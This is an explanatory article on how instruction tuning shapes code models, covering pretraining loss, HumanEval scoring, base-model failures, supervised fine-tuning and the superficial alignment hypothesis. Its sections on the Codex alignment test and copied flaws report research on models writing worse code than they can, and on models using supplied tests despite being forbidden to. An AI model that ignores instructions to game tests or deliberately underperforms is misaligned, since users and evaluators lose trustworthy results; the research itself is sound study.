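# Instruction tuning of code models: why pretraining is not enough, and how the tuning data shapes what a model follows

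## Code models, next-token training and instructions

A code model is a language model that can write computer programs because its training text included a great deal of source code. Programmers mostly use code models in editors, where the model suggests the next few lines, and in coding agents, which take a task in plain English, edit a project's files and run its tests. Developers usually build a code model in two stages. During pretraining, by far the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of files. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Instruction tuning then trains the base model further on requests paired with good responses. Companies often release the tuned model under the label "instruct".

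A base model continues text, whereas instruction tuning trains a model to answer requests. The two tasks overlap a good deal, so a base model can appear to follow an instruction when it is only continuing text that contains one.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as common words, fragments of rare words and punctuation marks. A vocabulary made for prose represents code inefficiently. When OpenAI adapted its general language model GPT-3 to programming, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that whitespace was the largest source of this inefficiency. They added tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

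Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the candidate for the next position. Training compares this forecast with the token that really comes next in the file. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real token, and the loss for a file of T tokens is the sum of these penalties:

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

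Here xₜ is the token at position t. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this on more text.

A three-line Python function shows what this rewards:

```python
def area(width, height):
    """Return the area of a rectangle."""
    return width * height
```

Suppose the model has processed everything up to `return width`. If it gives the multiplication sign a probability of 0.9, the penalty at that position is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives the sign only 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0. To keep the loss low, the model has to use the name `area` and the docstring, the quoted description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. By training this way on millions of files, the model learns a lot about programming.

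The loss sums over every token, though, so the docstring and the parameter names count as much as the arithmetic, even though nobody could predict the names with certainty. The correct token is whatever the file contains. If the programmer had typed `width + height` by mistake, the same loss would have trained the model to predict the plus sign. This kind of training doesn't involve running the function, and no term in the loss represents what a user might want from it.

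The loss falls smoothly as models grow. Chen and colleagues measured it on Python code held out of training and found it roughly proportional to N^−0.13, where N is close to the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore has a loss about a quarter lower.

Software generates text by drawing a token from the model's predicted probabilities, appending it to the input and repeating. This procedure does not itself detect when a task is finished. Chen and colleagues had to cut off their model's output as soon as it began a new line with a word such as `def` or `class`, because it would otherwise have kept writing more functions.

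### What the training text contains

Code models learn from more than programs. The research collaboration BigCode published the full inventory of the training data for its open model StarCoder. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes roughly 800 GB of text, of which about 11% was Java, 8% was Python and nearly 10% was Markdown, the plain-text format in which developers write much of their documentation. Another 7% came from GitHub issues, where users report bugs and developers reply, and 4% came from commits, which pair a code change with a short message describing it. For the successor model, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) added pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change, and reviewers' comments on them. The code corpus in *daVinci-LLM* (2026) includes forum text from 364 communities of the question-and-answer network Stack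 Exchange.

Much of this material already resembles a request followed by its fulfilment. A docstring states what a function should do, and the body implements it. A commit message describes the change made in the edited lines. In a notebook, which alternates explanatory text with runnable code, the paragraph above a block of code usually describes what the block will do. Li and colleagues call the two together a "natural instruction pair".

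The resemblance explains why a base model can often turn a description into working code, but the resemblance is imperfect. The same programmer usually writes both the docstring and the body, sometimes the body first, so the docstring is a description of existing code rather than a request for new code. Docstrings also leave out most of what people put in real requests, such as "keep the function's name", "don't use any libraries" or "explain it to me first".

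Developers now deliberately include pretraining data that resembles instruction data. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes training on 74 million commits. The model receives the commit message, the project's directory structure and a few relevant files, and has to predict which files change and how. The corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) adds task descriptions, commit messages and synthetic question answering to raw source files. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes pretraining that goes further, with synthetic code reviews, questions and answers about real repositories, and dialogues in which a teacher explains code to a student step by step.

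So the label "base" covers models with different kinds of pretraining. Developers may have trained a 2026 base model on a vast number of questions with answers before any tuning, whereas OpenAI trained its 2021 model on general text and then on Python files. Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures what tuning adds to a particular pretraining mixture, and the gap may well be smaller if that mixture already contained many requests.

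### One request in three forms

Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the longest word in a list, and the earliest such word if there is a tie. The developer can put this to a model as a comment to be continued:

```python
# Return the longest word in the list.
# If several words tie, return the earliest.
def longest_word(words):
```

The model's job is to carry on from the last line. This is ordinary completion, and it has exactly the form of pretraining.

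The developer may instead have written most of the function already and left a gap:

```python
def longest_word(words):
    best = words[0]
    for word in words[1:]:
        [gap]
    return best
```

Here the right output is only the condition `if len(word) > len(best):` and, below it, the line `best = word`. Adding a sentence of explanation or a second copy of the `return` line would break the program. Writing the missing piece of a program from the code before and after it is called infilling, or fill-in-the-middle.

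Finally, the developer can send a chat message: "Write a Python function that returns the longest word in a list. If several words tie, return the earliest one." The right answer is a complete function, perhaps with a remark about what happens when the list is empty. A tuned model receives this message inside a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that shows where the request ends and the response should begin.

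Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, tie these forms to two states of mind. In what they call flow mode, the programmer is in the middle of writing and wants the next or missing lines. In command mode, the programmer steps back and describes the goal in words. The distinction is useful because the same output can be good in one mode and useless in the other. For example, a chatty, self-contained answer suits a command but doesn't work as code to fill a gap.

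Code models learn infilling, which means filling a gap using the code on both sides of it, through next-token prediction on rearranged files. Developers cut a training file into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, move the middle to the end, and put special markers where the parts meet. The model still writes the middle one token at a time, but each prediction now has the form p(mₜ | prefix, suffix, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁), where mₜ is the token at position t of the middle. The order of the parts differs between model families. In its experiments with the small programming language Pharo, *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the prefix first for Qwen and the suffix first for Mellum. An editor that uses such a model has to use the same arrangement the model was trained on.

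### HumanEval and pass@1

Scoring a generated program by its similarity to a reference solution works poorly, because a programmer can write the same function correctly in many ways. Chen and colleagues tried a standard measure of textual overlap and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Their benchmark, HumanEval, instead runs the model's code against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. It has 164 Python problems, each of which gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already held solutions to many published exercises.

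The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all tests. Since the output varies between attempts, researchers often generate several programs per problem and average the results. Chen and colleagues report their 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on three of the problems. The model succeeds in 90% of attempts to add one to every number in a list, 17% of attempts to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% of attempts to write a decoder for a small text scrambler when shown the scrambler's code. On a test of these three problems, pass@1 would be (0.90 + 0.17 + 0.005) / 3, or about 36%.

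A related score, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimated pass@k for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct attempts out of five, pass@1 is 40%, while pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Pass@1 is the relevant score for a user who asks once and uses whatever the model returns.

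HumanEval began as a completion test, which suits a base model. Researchers can also present its problems as chat messages, and Chang and colleagues count it among their tests of instruction following. A tuned model's score may therefore reflect the prompt format as well as programming skill. In either format, the tests check only what the function does when it runs, so a model can score well and still ignore a request about style or length.

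HumanEval no longer separates the best models well, because they all score close to its maximum. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models score 95% or higher and attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the problems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on HumanEval's 164 problems with stricter tests. Scores ranged from 90.7% to 95.2%, a difference of about seven problems, and the margins of error for the top and bottom models overlapped. On the paper's own benchmark of business workflows, the same models scored from 19% to 67%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, and names HumanEval as an example.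 Older HumanEval scores don't show what models can do now, but they are still useful for comparing models from the same period, such as a 2023 base model and its tuned version.

### From Codex to coding agents

OpenAI described Codex, its adapted model, in July 2021. Codex reached 28.8% pass@1 on HumanEval, where GPT-3 had solved none of the problems, and a version of it powered GitHub Copilot, an editor assistant that opened to testers that summer. The Codex paper also reported a forerunner of tuning, in which further training on correct standalone functions raised the score to 37.7%. StarCoder followed on 4 May 2023 and gave outside researchers a strong base model with openly documented training data. The first tuned code models, including Code Alpaca, WizardCoder and OctoCoder, appeared the same year, as did Cursor, an editor built around conversation with a model. From 2024 on, developers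 increasingly handed whole tasks to coding agents. In the pattern Michels and colleagues describe, the developer states a task, and the agent reads the repository, changes files, runs the tests and repeats until the work is done or it needs a human. An autocomplete tool could draw on the half-written line, but an agent often starts from only a sentence or two of instructions, and if it misreads them it can change many files before anyone looks at the code.

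## Why a pretrained code model does not reliably do what it is asked

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the text that comes next, and the text that follows a request often doesn't fulfil it. Suppose the sentence "Write a Python function that returns the longest word in a list" appears in 100 training files. In 60 of them, mostly tutorials, a working function follows. In 25 exercise sheets, the next line is another exercise, and in 15 forum threads, someone replies by asking what the poster has tried so far. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly can't reduce its loss any further, yet it will still fail to produce a function in 40 of 100 attempts. Always choosing the most probable continuation would fix this example, but it would make things worse for a request that appears mostly on exercise sheets, because the model would always respond with another exercise.

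BigCode warns in its documentation for the base model StarCoderBase that commands like "Write a function that computes the square root." do not work well, because the model was trained on GitHub code. It repeats the warning for StarCoder2-7B, although that model's training text also included scientific preprints and Wikipedia.

A base model can produce the wrong kind of text, keep writing after the answer is complete, or copy flaws from the code around the request. Tuning largely removes the first two problems but does much less about copied flaws.

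### Continuing the request, and not stopping

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. One prompt describes Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asks for an original solution to her problem. The Llama base model continued with another question, about how Clara could decide what steps to take. The Gemma base model added a marking note about partial credit for good ideas. Both are likely next lines on an exam paper, but neither gives the requested solution.

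Many coding prompts ended with the three backticks that close a Markdown code block, and the base models frequently returned nothing in response. Cheng and colleagues suspect that closing backticks often come at the end of a document in the training text, so the model predicts that the document is over. They had to delete the backticks by hand to get code from the models.

The opposite error, running on after the answer as Codex did, has a similar origin. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a special token that marks the end of a document, and a document doesn't necessarily end where an answer would. Recent base models run on much less. Cheng and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to coding prompts from each model and counted those still unfinished after 4,000 tokens. These made up 4.32% of responses from the Gemma base model, 0.95% from Llama and 0.08% from Qwen. The tuned versions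 of Gemma and Llama had none, and tuned Qwen had 0.04%. But a response that answers the request, adds five unwanted functions and ends after 1,000 tokens counts as finished, so these figures show that runaway output is infrequent, not how often a base model stops in the right place.

### The Codex alignment test

Flaws that a model copies from its prompt are harder to diagnose, because the model may be unable to write better code. In an appendix to the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues looked for problems that would persist or get worse as models became more capable. They argued that, given how Codex was trained, it is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help. If so, it should complete confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, however well it can program.

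Since nobody knows whether a model like Codex has intentions, they replaced the idea with a definition that an experiment can check. A model is "intent misaligned" if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and two conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of outputting A.
2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

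A model's failure to do what the user wanted counts as misalignment only if the model was capable of doing it and could have detected that the user wanted it. The first condition separates misalignment from incompetence. "Capable" includes abilities that don't normally show. An ability counts if clever prompting or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used can bring it out, or if the model can do some other task that requires it.

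The team wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems. One of these functions should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns an empty list whenever the first planet is the one farther from the Sun. The team then gave the model 158 HumanEval tasks, each in three versions: one preceded by three problems with correct solutions, one preceded by three with buggy solutions, and one with no examples. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

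Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The comment helped only a little. With no examples before the task, Codex still did significantly worse than after correct ones, so its ordinary output was below the best it could produce.

The scores after correct examples are good evidence for the first condition. The second rests on an untested assumption by Chen and colleagues that fine-tuning could easily teach the model to detect an instruction to write correct code. The effect of buggy examples may also grow with model size partly because small models solve few problems even without buggy examples, which leaves little room for their scores to fall.

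Codex may simply have lacked robustness. Three buggy functions might be so unlike its training data that it can't write good code after them, in which case the first condition fails. The team thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos in code that often runs but gives a wrong answer. This reply is reasonable, but three neatly documented functions in a row, each of them wrong, are probably rarer on GitHub than a single bug.

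The comment's weak effect fits the general argument. A base model uses a comment, like any other line, as evidence of what kind of file it is in. A file with a comment warning about earlier bugs is, if anything, likely to contain more bugs.

### Completing code that already contains a bug

In the Codex test, the bugs were in neighbouring functions. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put them in the function the model had to finish. They define a potential bug as a small edit to the start of a correct program that makes the program fail if it keeps its original ending. For instance, they changed `+=` to `-=` in a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero.

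They built 1,896 such cases from HumanEval by reversing operators. They built a second set from programming contests by pairing rejected submissions with later, accepted ones from the same user. Four CodeGen and InCoder models, with 350 million to 6 billion parameters, then completed the programs. The ranges below give the lowest and highest pass@1 among the four models.

| Code the model had to continue | HumanEval with reversed operators | Contest submissions |
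|---|---|---|
| Correct start | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
| Task description, with little or no code | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |
| Start with a potential bug | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |

Some of this collapse comes from the task format. A programmer who noticed the wrong operator would go back and correct it, but a model that can only add text after the cursor has to work around it, which is sometimes impossible. Still, models did worse when given partial code with a bug than when given almost no code. A tool that discarded the draft when necessary would have avoided that loss.

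When Dinh and colleagues read through the best model's failures, they found that in 90% of cases it hadn't reacted to the bug and had written the same ending it usually wrote after the correct start. The models mostly ignored a change of one or two characters and continued with what programmers commonly write next. This differs somewhat from Codex, which wrote worse code when the examples around it were bad. Next-token training can plausibly produce both errors, since a reversed operator completely changes a program's meaning but barely changes which lines tend to follow it.

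Passing the finished program to a separate bug-fixing model raised pass@1 on the reversed-operator problems to between 22.5% and 25.2%. It also damaged programs that had started out correct, lowering the best model's score on those from 54.9% to 27.7%. On the contest problems, no method scored above 8.6%.

A model can also introduce a bug itself. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs that developers had since fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave each model all the code before the faulty line and asked for the next line. On average, a model produced about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original mistake. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 82.61%. The prompt didn't contain the faulty line, so the most likely source is the training data, which can include both the old and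 corrected versions of a file. GPT-4o is a tuned model and the request in its prompt was clear, so tuning had evidently not removed the tendency to reproduce these bugs.

### Copied flaws in tuned models

Even much stronger tuned models copy flaws from existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents had to fill in missing code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower. The drop was only 3.4% when agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated insecure ones. Instructions to be careful reduced the copying but did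 not eliminate it.

Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This measurement shows that the agents could often recognise flaws they had written, which is close to what the Codex team had to assume.

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) found almost no difference between base and tuned versions of smaller open models. When comments in the code asked for something insecure, 86.5% of the base models' outputs and 84.5% of the tuned models' outputs were vulnerable. Explicit instructions don't reliably override bad context either. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested how GitHub Copilot and Cursor respond to defective code that a programmer has commented out. Telling the assistants to ignore that code cut the resulting defects by at most 21.84%.

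However, *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools that includes its own experiments, found that current models mostly did not reproduce a vulnerability after a single insecure example. The examples were at most 2,000 characters long, whereas an agent in a repository searches for similar code to follow. That difference may explain the conflicting results, and it suggests that the influence of flawed code in the context depends on how closely it resembles what the model has to write.

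A model can also ignore an instruction not to use helpful information in its prompt. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard programming tasks. Pass@1 rose from between 15.5% and 24.4% with the description alone to between 37.2% and 54.7% when the prompt included the tests, whether or not it forbade the model to use them. The team attributes this to pretraining, which teaches a model to exploit every available clue. They tested no base models for comparison, so the explanation is plausible rather than established.

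### Prompts that make a base model answer

To get an answer from a base model, a user has to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is the answer. For small tasks, a comment followed by the first line of a function is enough. For conversation, BigCode offers the "Tech Assistant prompt", an opening text that StarCoderBase's developers say turns the model into a capable technical assistant.

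The most general method is to put worked examples in the prompt:

```python
# Task: return the smallest number in a list.
def smallest(numbers):
    return min(numbers)

# Task: count the vowels in a string.
def count_vowels(text):
    return sum(c in "aeiou" for c in text.lower())

# Task: return the longest word in a list.
```

After two repetitions of the pattern, a function is by far the most likely thing to follow the third comment. The pattern also gives software a place to cut the output, because the model will probably begin another line with `# Task:` after it finishes the function.

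Worked examples in the prompt can get a pretrained model to follow a format very well. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of factual knowledge in 31 languages, asked for bare answers such as a number or a place name. Base models given five worked examples kept to that format much better than tuned chat models, which often replied in full sentences or put "answer is" in front.

But small changes to the prompt can undo it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked models to list four properties of a concept. With one worked example, more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable. Three examples solved that, but when the two added examples leaned towards one type of property, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, about twice as far as the tuned models' answers did. Examples that show a base model the format of an answer therefore also influence its content, as the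 buggy examples influenced Codex.

The way a prompt ends matters as much as the examples in it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested base models on choices between fixed options. When the prompt broke off in the middle of a structured record, with only the choice missing, the models put about 90% of their probability on valid options. With a more loosely worded ending, the figure dropped below 10%.

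A prompt format that works for one model can fail with another. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same maths questions in four formats and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. It scored 38.2% on the question alone, 26.5% in Qwen's own chat template and 23.8% after four worked examples. It scored 0.0% in the template that DeepSeek had used to train its R1-Zero model, yet that template made the Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer. Finding the right format for each model takes trial and error, which can't be expected of a user who just types a request.

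### Base models that have already trained on requests

The result for the bare question seems odd at first, because a model that only continues documents should do worst when the prompt gives no clue that an answer should follow. Liu and colleagues investigated this by giving several base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding text. A second model judged whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the team called it a nearly pure base model.

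Their explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already trained on questions joined to their answers. Its developers said they used such data in pretraining, but the exact format is a guess. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions and finds that other base models behave differently.

Some developers of code models add instruction data during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and tuning that continues next-token training on chosen data. Qwen (2026), the model team at Alibaba, used trillions of tokens in this stage for its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team included a small amount of instruction data because natural documents dominate the mixture and instruction following "may not emerge reliably" from mid-training alone. Its stated aim was limited to monitoring performance on later tasks during training. The mixture also contained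 synthetic questions with answers, and recordings of coding agents working through tasks. Qwen still tuned the model afterwards to turn its knowledge into instruction following and to make its responses more consistent.

Developers rarely release the same model with and without early instruction data, so it is hard to tell how much the data contributes. ByteDance Seed did so in 2025, when it released *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn*, a 36-billion-parameter base model, alongside a version that had synthetic instruction data in its pretraining. The version with the data scored 81.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the version without it scored 61.3%. On MBPP, which consists of short Python exercises, the scores were 80.6% and 74.6%. On HumanEval they were 76.8% and 75.6%, a difference of about two problems.

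MBPP states its tasks as commands, while HumanEval provides a function to complete, so the pattern suggests that instruction data helps more with commands. One pair of models isn't enough to establish this, and two tests of factual knowledge went slightly the other way. ByteDance Seed also reports no instruction-following score for either base model, so the comparison shows how often their answers are correct but not how well they follow instructions.

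A code model doesn't need instruction tuning in order to program, as the completion scores of base models have shown since Codex. Some recent base models don't need it to answer a plain question either, but the best evidence for that is a perfect answering rate on maths questions, where the judge recorded only whether the model had attempted an answer. That result doesn't show whether an untuned model would also keep a function's name or avoid a forbidden library. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, a base model from the generation after Qwen2.5, still responded to Clara's difficulties with an unrelated fragment about enticing donors.

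The case for a separate tuning stage has weakened. The Qwen2.5 models probably answer requests because their developers included examples of requests with answers earlier in training, so these models are poor evidence that ordinary files alone teach a model to follow instructions. A code model still needs such examples, and its developers still tune it when they want dependable behaviour across many kinds of request.

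## What happens in the tuning step

Instruction tuning adjusts the model's parameters with the same next-token training as pretraining, but the text consists of requests paired with good responses. Only the responses count towards the loss. Chang and colleagues also call this step supervised fine-tuning, often shortened to SFT.

### From a pair to a training example

The training software first places each instruction and its response in a chat template. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical template, with a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a special token that marks the end. Some early templates were closer to ordinary prose. *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tuned StarCoder with a template that announces an instruction in a full sentence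 and then uses the headings "Instruction" and "Response". Coding agents also need a template for tool calls, which a later section describes.

The markers get their meaning from training. After thousands of examples in which a response follows the second marker, the model gives high probability to response-like text after that marker. An application that uses the model should therefore format its requests like the training examples.

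Training then minimises the average loss over the k pairs in the dataset:

(1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Each term is the same sum of token penalties as in pretraining, taken over the response tokens, including the end marker. The software masks the instruction, leaving its tokens out of the sum. The model still processes them, since every prediction in the response depends on them, but it isn't trained to predict how users phrase their requests. Masking is common but not essential. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues (2024), who got better results by including the instruction in the sum.

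This example uses the earlier request for a function that returns the longest word in a list. The response in the training pair is the bare function, followed by the end marker. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token in the response | Probability before tuning | Loss before | Probability after tuning | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def`, the first token | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
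| `word`, in the line `best = word` | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| End marker, after `return best` | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before tuning, the model gives `def` a probability of only 5%, because many other things could follow the request, such as another exercise. Once the function is under way, the base model already predicts the code well, so tuning has most of its effect at the first and last tokens. The loss gradient is larger when the correct token has a low probability. The model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. This is −0.95 for `def` but only −0.15 for `word`.

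The model learns to produce the end marker when its answer is complete. The software stops generating at this token, so developers no longer have to guess where to cut the output, as the Codex team did.

As in pretraining, the loss measures agreement with one particular text, not whether the code works. A correct function that uses the name `longest` where the dataset's response uses `best` would have a high loss at that token. Whoever assembles the dataset therefore has to make sure its responses are good.

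### How much training this takes

WizardCoder's published settings show how short the tuning stage can be. Luo and colleagues trained for 200 steps of 512 examples each, or 102,400 examples in all, which is about 1.3 passes through their dataset of about 78,000. They capped each example at 2,048 tokens, so the total was at most 210 million tokens.

Li and colleagues pretrained StarCoderBase on one trillion tokens, in 250,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. They then trained it for another 8,500 steps on Python, or about 34 billion tokens at the same batch size, to produce StarCoder, which Luo and colleagues tuned to make WizardCoder. The tuning used at most one token for every 4,900 or so in pretraining, and only some of those tuning tokens counted towards the loss. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was one-fifteenth of the peak rate in StarCoderBase's pretraining.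 Tuning still raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 33.6% to 57.3%.

Tuning does not have to change every parameter. Full tuning does, and it takes a great deal of memory for a model of StarCoder's size. Low-rank tuning, usually by a method called LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA instead. If W has 6,000 rows and 6,000 columns, it holds 36 million numbers, whereas two thin matrices of width 8 hold 96,000 in total. *Astraios* (Zhuo, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on StarCoder models, using Git commits and conversations as tuning data. For the largest model, LoRA trained 17.8 million parameters, while full tuning trained 15.5 billion. LoRA scored 38.08% on writing Python functions, against 38.47% for full tuning, and 27.50% on repairing them, against 29.88%. Full tuning had the best results overall,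 but LoRA came close.

### Following instructions with parts of the tuning removed

To find out how so little training can change a model's behaviour so much, Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of instruction tuning and measured how much instruction following remained. They used two base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instruction data, but OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any.

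For comparison, the team tuned each model normally on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with carefully chosen responses. A judge model then compared answers from the altered and normally tuned versions, with a correction for length. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on responses alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
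| Training only on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training only on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training only on short Python tasks (MBPP) | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training only on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training only on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

The team trained the model on responses alone by leaving the instruction part of the template empty. The model never trained on the connection between a request and its answer, yet it performed nearly as well as the normally tuned model. One possible explanation was that many responses begin by restating the request, which would let the model learn the connection anyway. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses do this. After the team removed most of these restatements, the OLMo model still won 43.3% of comparisons. The wording of the markers also made little difference, as the Llama model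 won 41.8% when meaningless labels replaced "user" and "assistant".

Hewitt and colleagues suspected that the base models had already learned which responses fit which requests. They tested this by drawing two instruction–response pairs at random and checking whether the model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the other pair's response:

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

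The Llama base model assigned a higher probability to the matching response than to a mismatched one in 80.4% of cases, and its tuned version did so in 77.4%, where chance would give 50%. The figures for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning did not improve this ability in either model. A base model that passes this test can still fail to answer requests, because it may assign a much higher probability to some other text, such as another exercise, than to either response. Training on responses makes response-like text more probable in general, and the model's existing link between instructions and responses then determines which response it writes.

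By a programmer's standards, though, the ranking test is easy. When the request is for a sorting function, a model can pass by giving a sorting function a higher probability than a biography. The test doesn't measure whether the model gives a correct sorting function a higher probability than a subtly wrong one.

Tuning on a single task gave more surprising results. Models tuned on MBPP saw just 374 requests for Python code, all answered with programs, yet they could answer ordinary questions in prose. Hewitt and colleagues found that the maths-trained model kept to its training format on similar problems. It answered most other requests normally, though it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples had. The chess-trained model was the exception and replied to almost everything with a chess game. The team speculates that this is partly because nearly all games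 start with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the response extremely predictable.

Finally, the team left the Llama base model untouched and multiplied its probabilities by those of a small set of rules:

pₐ(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a candidate for the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The first rule makes the end marker more probable as the response grows. The second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making the left angle bracket and the word "I" less likely. The third penalises any token that has already appeared in the response. Together, the three rules raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. The win rate was 10.4% without the end-marker rule, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the 15 token changes.

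The rules show that a crude change can make a base model answer, though not necessarily well. Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the three sample answers they printed really good. The repetition penalty would also be a bad rule for code, which has to repeat variable names exactly.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly selects a style and format the model can already produce. Hewitt and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis well.

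*The Imitation Game* (2026) checked where a tuned model's chosen tokens ranked among the base model's predictions on reasoning and maths problems. The two models had the same first choice at 78.9% of positions, and the tuned model's token ranked below third for the base model at only 5.5%. But a count of tokens can underestimate a change. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and that finding the other 5% could still be very hard. Small differences can matter in code too, because one reversed operator can ruin a function.

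Much of a benchmark gain from instruction tuning can come from learning the answer format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a 770-million-parameter model on hundreds of language tasks, with one example of each. On classification tasks it had not trained on, the share of answers in the right format rose from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, roughly the same as the 42.6% from guessing at random among the permitted labels. Code tests are much less vulnerable to this problem, because a random program in the right format almost never passes them.

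In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. They took Llama-2 base models and trained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores, to imitate Meta's finished chat models. This recovered all of the chat models' improvement in refusing harmful requests, but on average only 78% of their improvement in truthfulness and 58% in maths. Most of the change came in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and the last layer could imitate that part almost perfectly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) also finds that alignment training sharply narrows a model's range of likely outputs near the start of a response.

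In one example, copying the style with a new last layer fixed the base model's approach but not its arithmetic. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new last layer, it worked through the purchase step by step and got $204, $160 and $330, but added these up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

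### Evidence that tuning does more

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned several base models on growing numbers of examples. In maths and multi-step question answering, 100 examples were enough to eliminate most of the format errors that tuning could fix. Reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

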